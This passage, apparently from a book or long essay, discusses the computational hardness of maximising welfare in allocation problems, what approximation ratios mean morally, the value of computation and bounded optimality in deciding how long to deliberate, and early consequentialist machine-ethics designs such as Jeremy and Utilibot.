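In 2008 Jan Vondrák raised the guarantee to $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, with a method that waits until the end to assign any supplies. In each of many small rounds, it slightly raises the probability that each supply will go to the household that would gain most from it on average, given the probabilities so far. It then uses the final probabilities to pick a household for each supply at random.

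Let time run from 0 to 1, let $F(t)$ be the expected total at time $t$, and let $\text{OPT}$ be the best total. If the households received everything in the best allocation on top of what they had, the total would be at least $\text{OPT}$. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from those supplies must therefore add up to at least $\text{OPT} - F(t)$. The method chooses the household with the largest gain for each supply, so

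$$\frac{dF}{dt} \geq \text{OPT} - F(t), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad F(1) \geq \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right)\text{OPT}$$

No method using a polynomial number of value queries can do better. *Tight Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions* (Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák, 2007) proves this without assuming anything about P and NP. For two households, the argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a large number of supplies is secretly divided into two halves. A household with a share $x$ of one half and $y$ of the other has well-being $1 - (1-x)(1-y)$. If each household receives one complete half, both have well-being 1, for a total of 2.

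A coordinator who doesn't know the halves will almost always ask about bundles that contain nearly equal shares of each. After a small adjustment to the values, she gets the same answers as if there were no halves and well-being depended only on the overall share $\bar x$, according to $1 - (1 - \bar x)^2$. Her best choice would then be to split everything evenly, which gives each household $3/4$. She can't tell the two cases apart without exponentially many queries, so she can't guarantee more than 75%. With $k$ households and $k$ hidden parts, the limit is $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$, which is 65% for ten households and approaches 63% as $k$ grows.

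All the households in this proof have the same values. In such cases, giving each supply to a random household already attains $1 - 1/e$ on average, and a more sophisticated search does not improve the guarantee.

The coordinator can do slightly better by using demand queries, in which it names a price for every supply and asks a household which bundle it would buy. Feige and Vondrák (2010), in *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries*, show that these queries allow a ratio above $1 - 1/e$, though the improvement they prove is only about $10^{-12}$. They also prove that some fixed ratio below 1 is NP-hard to beat, even when each household cares about only a few supplies and can give the coordinator all its values in a short table, so that computing time is the only obstacle.

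### Complementarities

Assigning supplies one at a time can do arbitrarily badly when they are worth more together, as in the example of the fridge and the generator. Feige and Vondrák point out that with unrestricted values the task is at least as hard as set packing, so with $m$ supplies no fast method is likely to guarantee much more than $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the best possible total value. That is 10% for a hundred supplies and 1% for ten thousand. Because this share falls towards zero as $m$ grows, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant fraction of the best total unless P equals NP.

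When each household wants one particular bundle, a simple rule attains about this share. The coordinator divides the value each household puts on its bundle by the square root of the number of supplies in it, then serves households from the highest score down, skipping them if any supply in their bundle is already taken. The square root is a compromise between ranking by value alone and ranking by value per supply. Suppose one household wants all ten thousand supplies and values them at 2, while ten thousand others want one supply each and value it at 1. Ranking by value alone would serve the first household and attain 2 out of a possible 10,000. Now suppose the large bundle is worth 9,999 and only one other household exists. Ranking by value per supply would serve the household that wants a single item and attain 1 out of a possible 9,999. Dividing by the square root puts the single-item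 households first in the first case and the large bundle first in the second.

A coordinator limited to value queries does worse still. Mirrokni and colleagues show that it cannot guarantee a share much above the order of $(\log m)/m$ with a polynomial number of queries, even if supplies are never worth less together than apart. Lehmann and colleagues prove that the greedy method keeps a weaker guarantee when owning other supplies can raise the value of a new one only by a limited amount.

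### The minimum and the product

Researchers call the problem of maximising the minimum the Santa Claus problem, after a Santa who wants the least happy child to be as happy as possible. Even when values are additive, guaranteeing more than half the best possible minimum is NP-hard, and the known fast methods guarantee far less than half. Chen and colleagues give a fast method that guarantees a share on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ households. Another method guarantees a share of roughly $m^{-\varepsilon}$ for $m$ supplies and any constant $\varepsilon$ above zero, but its running time grows like $m$ to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, with ten thousand supplies and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the share would be about 40% and the method would take about $10^{40}$ steps. Nobody knows whether a fast method could guarantee any constant share.

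Constant-factor guarantees exist if each supply has one fixed value and households differ only in which supplies they can use. The standard approach starts with a linear program that, for a target $T$, assigns each household fractions of bundles worth at least $T$ to it. Each household's fractions must add up to one, and the fractions of all assigned bundles containing a given supply must add up to at most one. The highest feasible target, $T^*$, is an upper bound on the best minimum.

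Boehmer and Huang (2026) prove in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* that the best minimum is always at least $T^*/3.4$. They draw a network with a point for every sufficiently valuable bundle a household could receive, and link bundles for different households that share a supply. An allocation is a choice of one point per household with no links between the chosen points. A theorem from topology guarantees that such a choice exists, but gives no fast way to find it. If $T^*$ is 100, the coordinator can be sure that some allocation gives every household at least 29, without knowing which one. The best fast method for producing an allocation guarantees only 25.

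Large, indivisible items cause most of the difficulty, so generators are much harder to distribute fairly than sacks of grain. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) cites a result by Bezáková and Dani for additive values that guarantees every household at least the best possible minimum, minus the value of the most valuable item. If no item is worth more than 1% of the best minimum, every household gets at least 99% of that minimum. For values with diminishing returns, the paper proves a guarantee of close to $1 - 1/e$ of the best minimum when every item is small relative to it.

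For the product, theorists measure the ratio in terms of the geometric mean, so that it doesn't shrink merely because there are more households. For eight years, the best guarantee with additive values was $1/e^{1/e}$, about 69%. *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised it by a small constant. It builds on a more recent method with the same guarantee, which turns fractional bundles into whole ones. That method does as badly as 69% only if nearly every household's fractional bundle consists of shares of a few very valuable items, adding up to $1 - 1/e$ of an item, and other items worth little. In those cases, the improved method assigns most of the valuable items first and then shifts the minor ones towards households that missed out.

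Viswanathan also cites results showing that guaranteeing more than about 94% is NP-hard and that the Unique Games Conjecture implies a slightly stronger limit of 93%. With the product, unlike the sum, a method that leaves a single household with nothing has a ratio of zero, however well everyone else does.

| What the coordinator maximises | Guaranteed share | Share that is hard to exceed |
|---|---|---|
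| Sum, additive values | 100% | none |
| Sum, diminishing returns | 63% | 63% |
| Sum, each household wants one bundle | about $1/\sqrt{m}$ | about $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Minimum, additive values | order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 50% |
| Product, additive values | just over 69% | 93% |
| Product, diminishing returns | 28% | 63% |

Complementarities also make it harder to maximize the product of agents' utilities, known as Nash social welfare. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) proves that even approximating the maximum is NP-hard in this case.

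### When exact answers are possible

Some problems have enough structure to be solved exactly. If goods are substitutes in the strict sense that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another, a coordinator can find the best total with a kind of auction. All prices start at zero. Each household names its favourite bundle, and the coordinator slightly raises the price of every item that more than one household wants. She repeats this until no item is in dispute. Lehmann and colleagues explain that this gets as close to the best total as she likes, and that linear programming finds it exactly in polynomial time.

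Maximizing the product or the minimum is NP-hard even with only two households that have identical values. Having few kinds of item helps more than having few households. Nguyen and Elbassioni show that with one kind of item, the problem is tractable for the minimum, the product and the means in between. With two kinds, the minimum is still tractable, whether the product is tractable is unknown, and the other means with a fixed finite $p$ below 1 are NP-hard. But for any fixed number of kinds, a fast method gets within any chosen percentage of the best, and its running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

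If there are few households and few kinds of item, the coordinator can usually remove even that. With three households and four kinds of item, twelve whole numbers describe any allocation, whether there are a hundred tents or a billion. A computer can solve integer programs with a fixed number of variables in polynomial time, though the time grows very quickly as the number of variables increases. *High-Multiplicity Fair Allocation Using Parametric Integer Linear Programming* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2020) uses related methods to find allocations in which nobody prefers another person's bundle and nobody could gain without someone else losing.

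The most useful structure for large groups of agents is that effects often reach only near neighbours. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001), describe this with a coordination graph, which has a point for each agent and a link between any two whose actions affect the same part of total welfare. Suppose four crews work around a lake, and the total is

$$Q_1(a_1, a_2) + Q_2(a_2, a_4) + Q_3(a_1, a_3) + Q_4(a_3, a_4)$$

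where $a_i$ is what crew $i$ does. Crew 4 appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. For each combination of actions by crews 2 and 3, the coordinator works out crew 4's best reply and stores the resulting value in a new table, $e_4(a_2, a_3)$. Crew 4 then drops out of the problem. She removes crew 3 in the same way, then crew 2, and picks the best action for crew 1. Going back through the tables in reverse order gives the best action for each of the others.

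With only four crews, this method saves nothing. With thirty crews around the lake, each with two possible actions, there are about a billion combinations, but the method needs only about 230 table lookups. The number of lookups grows exponentially only with the width of the graph, a measure closely related to treewidth. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that if the graph is a tree, two sweeps of messages between neighbours are enough. If the graph has loops, agents can still pass messages around it, but the result may be only approximately best.

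The same idea applies to the earlier plan with sixty actions, some of which clash. If the actions form a row and each clashes only with those next to it, finding the largest group without clashes is easy. Over many time steps, however, local effects spread. What crew 1 does this week changes crew 2's situation next week and crew 3's the week after, so the long-run value of a state is rarely an exact sum of local parts. Guestrin and colleagues approximate it by such a sum and use a linear program to choose the weights. Their results were close to the best achievable in the problems they tested, but they acknowledge that the method has no general guarantee of quality.

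### What a ratio measures

An approximation ratio is meaningful only if the scale of value has a meaningful zero. Suppose the best outcome is worth 100 and the coordinator finds one worth 50, so she has attained 50% of the best. Adding 900 to the value of every outcome leaves people exactly as well off as before, but the two outcomes are now worth 1,000 and 950, and she has attained 95%.

Expected-utility theory gives no reason to prefer either description. For any constants $a > 0$ and $b$,

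$$\sum_o P(o \mid a')\,\bigl(aW(o) + b\bigr) = a \sum_o P(o \mid a')\,W(o) + b$$

for every action $a'$, so changing the unit and the zero leaves the ranking of actions as it was. An agent who always finds the best action never needs to know where zero is. An agent who settles for a fixed share of the best does.

The theorems about allocation set the zero point by assuming that an empty bundle is worth nothing. The ratio then measures how much of the good that the supplies could have done was achieved, which is a sensible measure for relief work. It can still give surprising answers when people already have some well-being. In the first example, household 3 had 25 whatever it received. Giving household 2 only the pump produced a sum of 78, which is 62% of the best sum, 125. Without household 3's 25, the sum is 53 out of 100, or 53%.

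A consequentialist who counts everyone's welfare faces an extreme version of this. If eight billion people each have a well-being of 1, a decision that lets eight thousand of them die still achieves 99.9999% of the best total.

Measuring from the worst available option would make the choice of zero irrelevant, but an option's score would then depend on alternatives nobody would choose. With options worth 0, 50 and 100, the middle one is halfway between the worst and the best. Adding an option worth −900 puts the option worth 50 at 95% of the way.

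How good an approximation is can also depend on whether we count gains or losses. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger and the best plan saves 990. A method guaranteed to save at least half as many as the best plan would save at least 495, but it could let 505 people die, when the best plan loses only 10. The plan that saves the most people is also the one that loses the fewest, but when an agent can only approximate that plan, a guarantee on the number saved may not keep the number of deaths close to the minimum.

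The problem of clashing actions shows how much approximation guarantees can differ. The coordinator can look for the largest group without clashes or, equivalently, the smallest number of actions to drop. To approximate the smallest number, she picks any remaining clash, drops both actions, and repeats until no clashes are left. Every acceptable plan has to drop at least one action from each of these pairs, so she drops at most twice as many as necessary. But if thirty of the sixty actions have to go, she could drop all sixty and still meet this guarantee, leaving her with nothing to do. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee that the group she keeps will be at least some fixed fraction of the largest possible size.

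Guarantees stated as a difference avoid the problem with zero. Bezáková and Dani's result, that the worst-off household loses at most the value of one item, means the same wherever zero is set. But when allocations are ranked by the product of the households' well-being, moving one household's zero can change which allocation is best. For example, well-being of 4 and 4 gives a higher product than 1 and 9, 16 to 9. If moving the first household's zero adds 10 to its well-being in both allocations, the second allocation has the higher product, 99 to 56.

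### Who receives the help

Two allocations with nearly equal totals can help entirely different people. If the coordinator can evacuate a village of 100 or a village of 99, but not both, choosing the smaller one achieves 99% of the best total but leaves all 100 people in the larger village behind.

A strict utilitarian will reply that only the total benefit matters, not who receives it, and that the loss is one life either way. But people who believe that each person has a claim to help will want to know what decided who got it. For East and West, the order of the list decided. Taking the pump first left West with 3 and taking it last gave West 9, while East had 12 both times. Drawing the order at random would at least make the procedure impartial.

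The guarantee that an approximation ratio gives each household depends on the welfare function. If a method attains a quarter of the best possible minimum, every household gets at least that much. A ratio for the sum guarantees nothing to any particular household, and a ratio for the product guarantees almost as little. With a hundred households, a method could attain 69% of the best geometric mean by giving 99 of them what they would have had in the best allocation and the last one about $10^{-16}$ of what it would have had.

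### Good enough

Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions for reasons like these. Consequentialism, strictly interpreted, requires the best outcome. Anyone who accepts less has to explain why a particular distance from the best is acceptable, and the acceptable distance might vary from case to case. A provable approximation ratio limits the distance but doesn't show that it is acceptable, since even the guaranteed distance can be morally intolerable.

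The natural reply is that we aren't morally required to choose the best action. Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough, and in the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote defended a form of consequentialism on which an act can be right if its consequences are good enough. Stenseke considers a similar reply, that an act can be permissible without being optimal, and answers that someone still has to say where the threshold of permissibility lies and why. He allows that people may be able to justify a threshold in particular contexts.

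Stenseke is right about that, and satisficing has a computational difficulty as well. Whether some allocation has welfare of at least $t$ is the yes/no question that theorists use to prove that maximizing welfare is NP-hard. A satisficer with a demanding threshold therefore has as hard a problem as someone who wants the best. Satisficing makes the problem easier only if the threshold is low enough for a fast method to reach, and there is no reason why the morally right threshold should be that low. An algorithm's guarantee of 63% of the maximum welfare, for example, doesn't make 63% morally good enough.

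Still, a common objection to satisficing doesn't apply to approximation. The objection is that satisficing lets people choose a worse option when they know of a better one that would require no more of them. The coordinator who uses the greedy method doesn't know of a better allocation, so she isn't turning one down.

She can also often show that she has done better than the general guarantee. With diminishing returns, no bundle is worth more than the sum of its separate items, so adding up the highest value any household puts on each supply gives an upper limit on the total. For East and West this is $10 + 6 + 6 = 22$. Her total of 15 is therefore at least 68% of the best possible total, and at most 7 below it.

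The quality of the data is one independent reason to accept an answer within a particular distance of the best. Suppose her estimate of each allocation's welfare could be up to 10% too high or too low. The allocation that looks best might then have only $0.9/1.1$, or about 82%, of the highest true welfare, so it would make little sense to spend years closing a 1% gap in the estimates. This would not justify using a method that guarantees only 1% of the highest welfare.

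## Deciding how much to calculate

Estimating expected welfare to within 0.01 takes about 18,450 simulation runs. At ten runs a second, the coordinator waits about half an hour. If she is deciding where to send a surgical team, people may die while she waits. These deaths are consequences of how she decides, so a consequentialist has to count them.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) credits the statistician I. J. Good with distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality means maximising expected utility as if thinking took no time, and type II means maximising it after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating.

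### What a calculation is worth

Suppose an earthquake has destroyed a school and a factory, and the coordinator has one surgical team. At the school, the team would save 10 people. At the factory, it would save 16 if the night shift was inside and 2 if not, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. The team would save an expected 9 people at the factory, so if she had to decide now, she would choose the school.

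She also has the factory's shift records, and she could work out from them which number is right. She would then choose the factory if the number is 16 and the school if it is 2, so she could expect to save $(16 + 10)/2 = 13$ people. Before counting the delay, that is 3 more than she could expect to save without the calculation. If each minute of delay reduces the number of people she can expect to save by 0.2 wherever the team goes, a ten-minute calculation gives a net gain of 1 life, and a twenty-minute calculation gives a net loss of 1.

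Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined this quantity, the value of computation, in 1991. For a single calculation $c$ it is

$$\text{VOC}(c) = E\left[\max_a U(a \mid c)\right] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected welfare of action $a$ as the agent now sees it, and $U(a \mid c)$ is its expected welfare once she knows the result of $c$. The first two terms differ only if some result would change her choice. If the team would save 9 or 7 people at the factory, the records would be worthless to her, because she would choose the school either way.

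The agent can often also choose how long to calculate. Suppose 100 people are injured and a coordinator must decide the order in which to move them to hospital. Moving them in order of arrival would save 60. With one minute of analysis, the coordinator can find an order that would save 8 more, ignoring the delay, and each further minute adds half as many as the one before. Each minute of delay causes 1.5 more deaths.

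| Minutes of analysis | Survivors before counting delay | Lives lost to delay | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 68 | 1.5 | 66.5 |
| 2 | 72 | 3 | 69 |
| 3 | 74 | 4.5 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 75 | 6 | 69 |
| 20 | 76 | 30 | 46 |

She should stop after three minutes, because the third minute saves 2 lives and loses 1.5, while the fourth would save only 1. If she analysed the problem for twenty minutes, she would find almost the best possible order but save 14 fewer people than if she had done no analysis.

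Stopping as soon as the next step would lose more than it gains works here because each minute of calculation gains less than the one before. This rule can fail when calculations are useful only in combination. Suppose the factory has two shifts, each with 6 people whom the team could save if they were inside, and each shift is inside with probability one half. The team could still save 10 people at the school. Checking one shift can't change the coordinator's choice, since finding it inside raises the expected number saved at the factory only to 9. But if both shifts were inside, the team could save 12 there. If each check means 0.1 fewer lives saved, a coordinator who looks only one step ahead stops at once. A better plan is to check one shift and then, only if it was inside, check the other. This gains $\tfrac14 \times 2 = 0.5$ lives on average and loses 0.15.

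Russell and Wefald's full definition therefore assumes that the agent continues optimally after the first calculation, and subtracts the cost of the later calculations too. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the agent should stop when no calculation has positive value in this sense. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that the one-step rule never continues calculating when the optimal policy would stop, so it can err only by stopping too early. It also proves that the expected number of calculations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one calculation. In the first earthquake example, perfect information is worth 3 lives and each minute of calculation costs 0.2 lives, so the optimal policy spends at most 15 minutes calculating on average.

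One-step rules can work well in practice. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes an Othello program that chose its search steps by their estimated value. It soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. But the paper also shows that looking one step ahead isn't justified in general. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* discusses a medical application, in which a program decides how much effort to put into a problem before acting or moving on to another.

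### The regress

The coordinator could read the gain from each minute of analysis in the table of survivors, but in practice she would have to estimate it, which also takes time. If she spends one minute working out that three minutes of analysis is best, she saves 68 people, while a colleague who skips this step and always analyses for two minutes saves 69.

She could first consider whether that minute of planning is worthwhile, but this takes time too. If she spent seven minutes on such questions before beginning the analysis, she would save 59 people, fewer than if she had moved the injured in the order they arrived. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* calls this the regress problem, in which a theory of rational choice that accounts for limits on thinking generates a series of higher-order decision problems.

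Deciding what to calculate, known as metareasoning, can be harder than the original problem. It is a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are calculations, plus one action that ends deliberation. If there are thirty possible calculations and each answers a yes/no question, then each question is unasked, answered yes or answered no, so there are $3^{30}$ states, about 200 trillion. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) cites a proof that optimal metareasoning is computationally harder than optimal reasoning.

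### Three hard versions

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three kinds of metareasoning problems are computationally hard. In each, the agent has a fixed amount of time to think.

In the first, she divides her time among several problems. A newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. More computing time on a city's routes saves more money, and the company knows exactly how much more. With five hours, it does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5 units. With six hours, it does best to skip the first two cities and spend all six on the third, saving 4 units.

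Deciding how to divide the time among problems is NP-complete, by a reduction from the knapsack problem of packing enough value into a limited weight. Suppose problem $i$ yields nothing for its first $c_i$ steps, then one unit per step up to a maximum of $v_i$. An agent with $C + V$ steps who wants a total gain of $V$ needs $V$ productive steps, so she can spend at most $C$ steps on the unproductive ones. She has to find problems whose $c_i$ add up to at most $C$ and whose $v_i$ add up to at least $V$, which is the knapsack problem with weights $c_i$ and values $v_i$.

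If returns to thinking always diminish, dividing the time is tractable, because each minute can go to whichever problem gains most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm think this condition usually fails, since many algorithms have a set-up phase that produces no improvement. Even then, the problem is only weakly hard, like dividing supplies between two households. A table of the best saving for each number of minutes would solve the newspaper company's problem in about 90,000 comparisons.

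In the second version, the agent decides which options to investigate before choosing one. For example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or choose not to dig, and not digging is worth 1. Site A has a 1/8 chance of gold worth 5, site B has a 1/2 chance of silver worth 3, and site C has a 1/2 chance of copper worth 2. Testing A or C takes two units of time, and testing B takes three. The tests at B and C are always right, but the test at A is slightly unreliable. With five units of time, the robot should test B first, then test A if it finds silver and C if it doesn't.

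Deciding which option to test first is NP-hard even if each test has two possible results and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The agent wants to maximise her chance of finding an option worth 1 in the time available, which again leads to the knapsack problem. The proof uses very small, finely adjusted probabilities, so the result may matter little to someone who can only estimate probabilities roughly.

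In the third version, the doctor chooses tests to find out which disease a patient has. Suppose there are forty possible diseases, only one of which is treatable, and the treatment is dangerous for anyone with another disease. The doctor has time for five tests. If the patient has the treatable disease, each test will rule out a known set of the others. To be sure of the diagnosis, she needs five tests that together rule out all thirty-nine. Finding them is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and here the hardness doesn't depend on precise numbers.

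If the same disease can produce different results on the same test, the problem is PSPACE-hard, because the doctor's plan has to branch on results she can't predict. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this their most significant result. They also give an example in which the best first test could never be enough on its own, so an agent who looked only one step ahead would choose a different test.

They say that these results prove only that the optimal policy under decision theory isn't always feasible, and are not an argument against metareasoning. Their suggested topics for future research include meta-metareasoning, which would control the metareasoning.

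### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian avoid asking for the best calculation in each case. They ask which program would do best on a given machine in the situations it is likely to meet. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected value of what happens when it runs program $l$ in a range of environments $\mathbf{E}$, a bounded-optimal program is

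$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

This value already reflects every delay, including time spent deciding what to calculate. A program that finds the perfect chess move after the clock has run out scores nothing for it. The definition can also always be met. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as all the others.

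The designer does the optimising once, before any emergency. If it takes 1,000 hours to find a good triage rule and hospitals then use it a million times, that comes to 3.6 seconds of design time per use. The coordinator can follow the two-minute rule without knowing why two minutes is a good length.

Russell and Subramanian find the best program for a simple agent that has a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If each minute of delay reduces the value of the result by the same amount, the agent should run the one procedure whose quality minus this total loss is greatest. In the triage example, this is the three-minute analysis. If the agent has a known deadline, it should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

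When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in turn can be better than running only one. Suppose the coordinator has to name a destination when a helicopter lands, and it is equally likely to land at any moment in the next ten minutes. A quick rule takes one minute and would save 4 people. A full analysis takes five minutes and would save 8. If she has no answer ready, she saves nobody.

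| Program | Expected number saved |
|---|---|
| Quick rule only | $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ |
| Full analysis only | $0.5 \times 8 = 4$ |
| Quick rule, then full analysis | $0.5 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 8 = 5.2$ |

Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that sorts each letter before the next one arrives. The best sequence of procedures outperformed the best single procedure by about 7% at the arrival rate at which both performed best.

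The designer's calculation can be hard too. With $n$ procedures there are up to $2^n$ sequences to consider. Russell and Subramanian give polynomial-time methods for some patterns of deadline, but they cite a proof that a designer who can learn about the deadline only by asking for one probability at a time may need exponentially many queries. Searching larger classes of programs is far harder. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, so nobody could find the best chess program for that machine by trying them all.

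Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as any other program does on the original machine. When the deadline is unknown, a program can meet this standard by running the best one-minute analysis, then the best two-minute analysis, then the best four-minute analysis, and so on, doubling the time at each step. If the deadline comes after 100 minutes, the program has completed the 32-minute analysis. The longest completed analysis always takes up more than a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times as fast makes up the difference.

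The designer's information doesn't have to be exact either. If every procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program is within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ of the best. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the program she chooses and underrate a better one.

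Under bounded optimality, the regress no longer arises during the emergency, but the designer still has to decide when to stop improving the program. She also needs to know which situations the program will be used in. A triage rule that is best for an average day could do very badly in an epidemic, yet it would still count as optimal under the definition if epidemics were rare enough in $\mathbf{E}$.

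### Breadth and depth

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues apply the idea of limited computation to ethics. They call $b$, their count of parties and links, the breadth of an agent's moral reasoning, and the horizon $H$ its depth. The reasoning then costs

$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p$$

The first term is the cost of describing the situation, and the second is the cost of following its consequences, with $p$ at least 1. If the agent has a budget $B$, then

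$$H \leq \left(\frac{B}{\beta b} - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/p}$$

so considering more parties means looking less far ahead.

This model leaves out the search through courses of action, and the following table shows how much that matters. The table assumes a budget of 1,000, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = p = 1$. The last column also assumes two possible actions at each step and a planner who follows every sequence separately, which multiplies the second term by $2^H$.

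| Breadth $b$ | Longest horizon, one course of action | Longest horizon, all courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 3 |
| 50 | 15 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

For a planner who has to search in this way, leaving half the parties out of her concern lets her look only one step further ahead. A better search method would help much more.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with content moderation on a small social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector. The extremists are linked to each other, as are the moderates, and the connector is linked to all four. Polarisation starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates, then spreads along the links. Sanctioning someone reduces their polarisation to 0.2 and their influence to a tenth, but causes resentment that raises their polarisation later and fades by 5% a step. Welfare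 falls as polarisation and disagreement rise, so every total is negative.

| Steps counted | No sanctions | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner with $H = 2$ sanctions the connector as well as the extremists. With $H = 10$ she sanctions only the extremists, which is also the best of these three options in the long run. Planning with $H = 2$ instead lowers long-run welfare by about 0.32. The two planners have the same values and facts, so they disagree only because one looks further ahead. The ranking of the options changes when the planner counts seven steps.

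Kanwal and colleagues' equations suggest that the reversal occurs because a sanctioned connector has too little influence to calm the extremists. They attribute it instead to resentment that spreads from the connector through the whole network. At the seventh step, the extremists' polarisation is 0.57 if the planner has sanctioned the connector and 0.31 if not, but the moderates' polarisation is lower with the sanction, at 0.04 compared with 0.12.

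Too little breadth can be as harmful as too little depth. If the planner treats the extremists and the connector as one group, she has to sanction all three or none, and she loses the same 0.32 however far ahead she looks. If she groups only the two extremists together and the two moderates together, she can still choose the best option. This reduces $b$ from 11 to 5 if links within groups are ignored. The example favors a planner who groups people, because the model still gives her the true consequences of each option. In practice, a rough description would probably also make her predictions worse.

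Choosing $b$ and $H$ is another metareasoning problem. Kanwal and colleagues judge a choice by its regret, the welfare lost compared with an agent who has no limits. A planner can't compute the regret of a short horizon in her own case without knowing what the long horizon recommends, so she has to rely on earlier cases in which the long-run results became clear, or on someone else who had time to study them.

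Kanwal and colleagues also map ethical theories by breadth and depth. Utilitarians consider many parties to a moderate depth, and contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider a few parties in great depth. Virtue ethicists act at once on learned dispositions, so their horizon is zero. Kanwal and colleagues call the map a caricature, and nothing in utilitarianism favours a moderate horizon over a long one. The map also leaves out differences in how much computation the search takes, such as the difference between maximising the sum and maximising the minimum.

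## Machines that choose by consequences

A designer can decide in advance how much a machine will calculate by limiting the options, people and future steps it considers. Designers of machines that choose by consequences have relied on such limits from the start. Many also have the machine look up answers worked out earlier.

### Early designs

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe Jeremy, a program for finding the action that would produce the most net pleasure. The user enters each action and the name of each person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure and one of three likelihoods for each person. Jeremy converts the levels to numbers from 2 to −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and adds up the results.

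Suppose a clinic could open tonight or tomorrow. Opening tonight is somewhat likely to be very pleasurable for a patient in pain and very likely to be somewhat displeasurable for a tired nurse, so it scores $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. Opening tomorrow is somewhat likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the patient and makes no difference to the nurse, so it scores $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and Jeremy recommends it.

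Comparing five actions that each affect a hundred people takes only 500 multiplications, because the user has already listed the actions, predicted their effects and judged what the effects are worth. Jeremy only has to calculate and compare the totals. Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version could follow the theory better than a person, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider all possible actions. Strict arithmetic and impartiality are plausible advantages, but considering every action becomes impractical when actions can be combined, since thirty yes/no decisions produce more than a billion possible actions for the user to type in.

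Jeremy's scale also cannot represent rare disasters, because its lowest likelihood is 0.2. If releasing water from the dam carries a one-in-a-million chance of collapse, and the user enters all two million people downstream, Jeremy's calculation overstates the chance of harm by a factor of 200,000. If the user leaves those people out, the calculation omits the danger to them.

Christopher Cloos proposed Utilibot, a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, in a paper for a symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005). He planned to use Bayesian networks to model the health of people in a home and the condition of their surroundings, and a Markov decision process to choose the robot's actions. A home with forty yes/no features has about a trillion possible states, so the designer has to choose a few features and ignore the rest.

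In 2018 Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield described a robot that simulates several actions before performing one. In their experiments, a second robot played the part of a person walking towards danger. The first robot simulated walking to each of a few places, predicted where it and the person would end up, and scored each result by how safe both would be. Choosing among five actions this way takes five simulations, but simulating every sequence of ten such actions would take $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

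| Design | What it takes in | What it computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | The user's estimates for each action and person | A weighted sum for each action | Actions and people the user doesn't enter, rare events, later decisions |
| Utilibot | Information about a home and the people in it | A plan for their safety and well-being | Features missing from the model, people elsewhere |
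| Simulating robot | The positions of the robot, a person and a danger | The predicted safety of each candidate action | Most possible movements, other people, anything after the movement ends |

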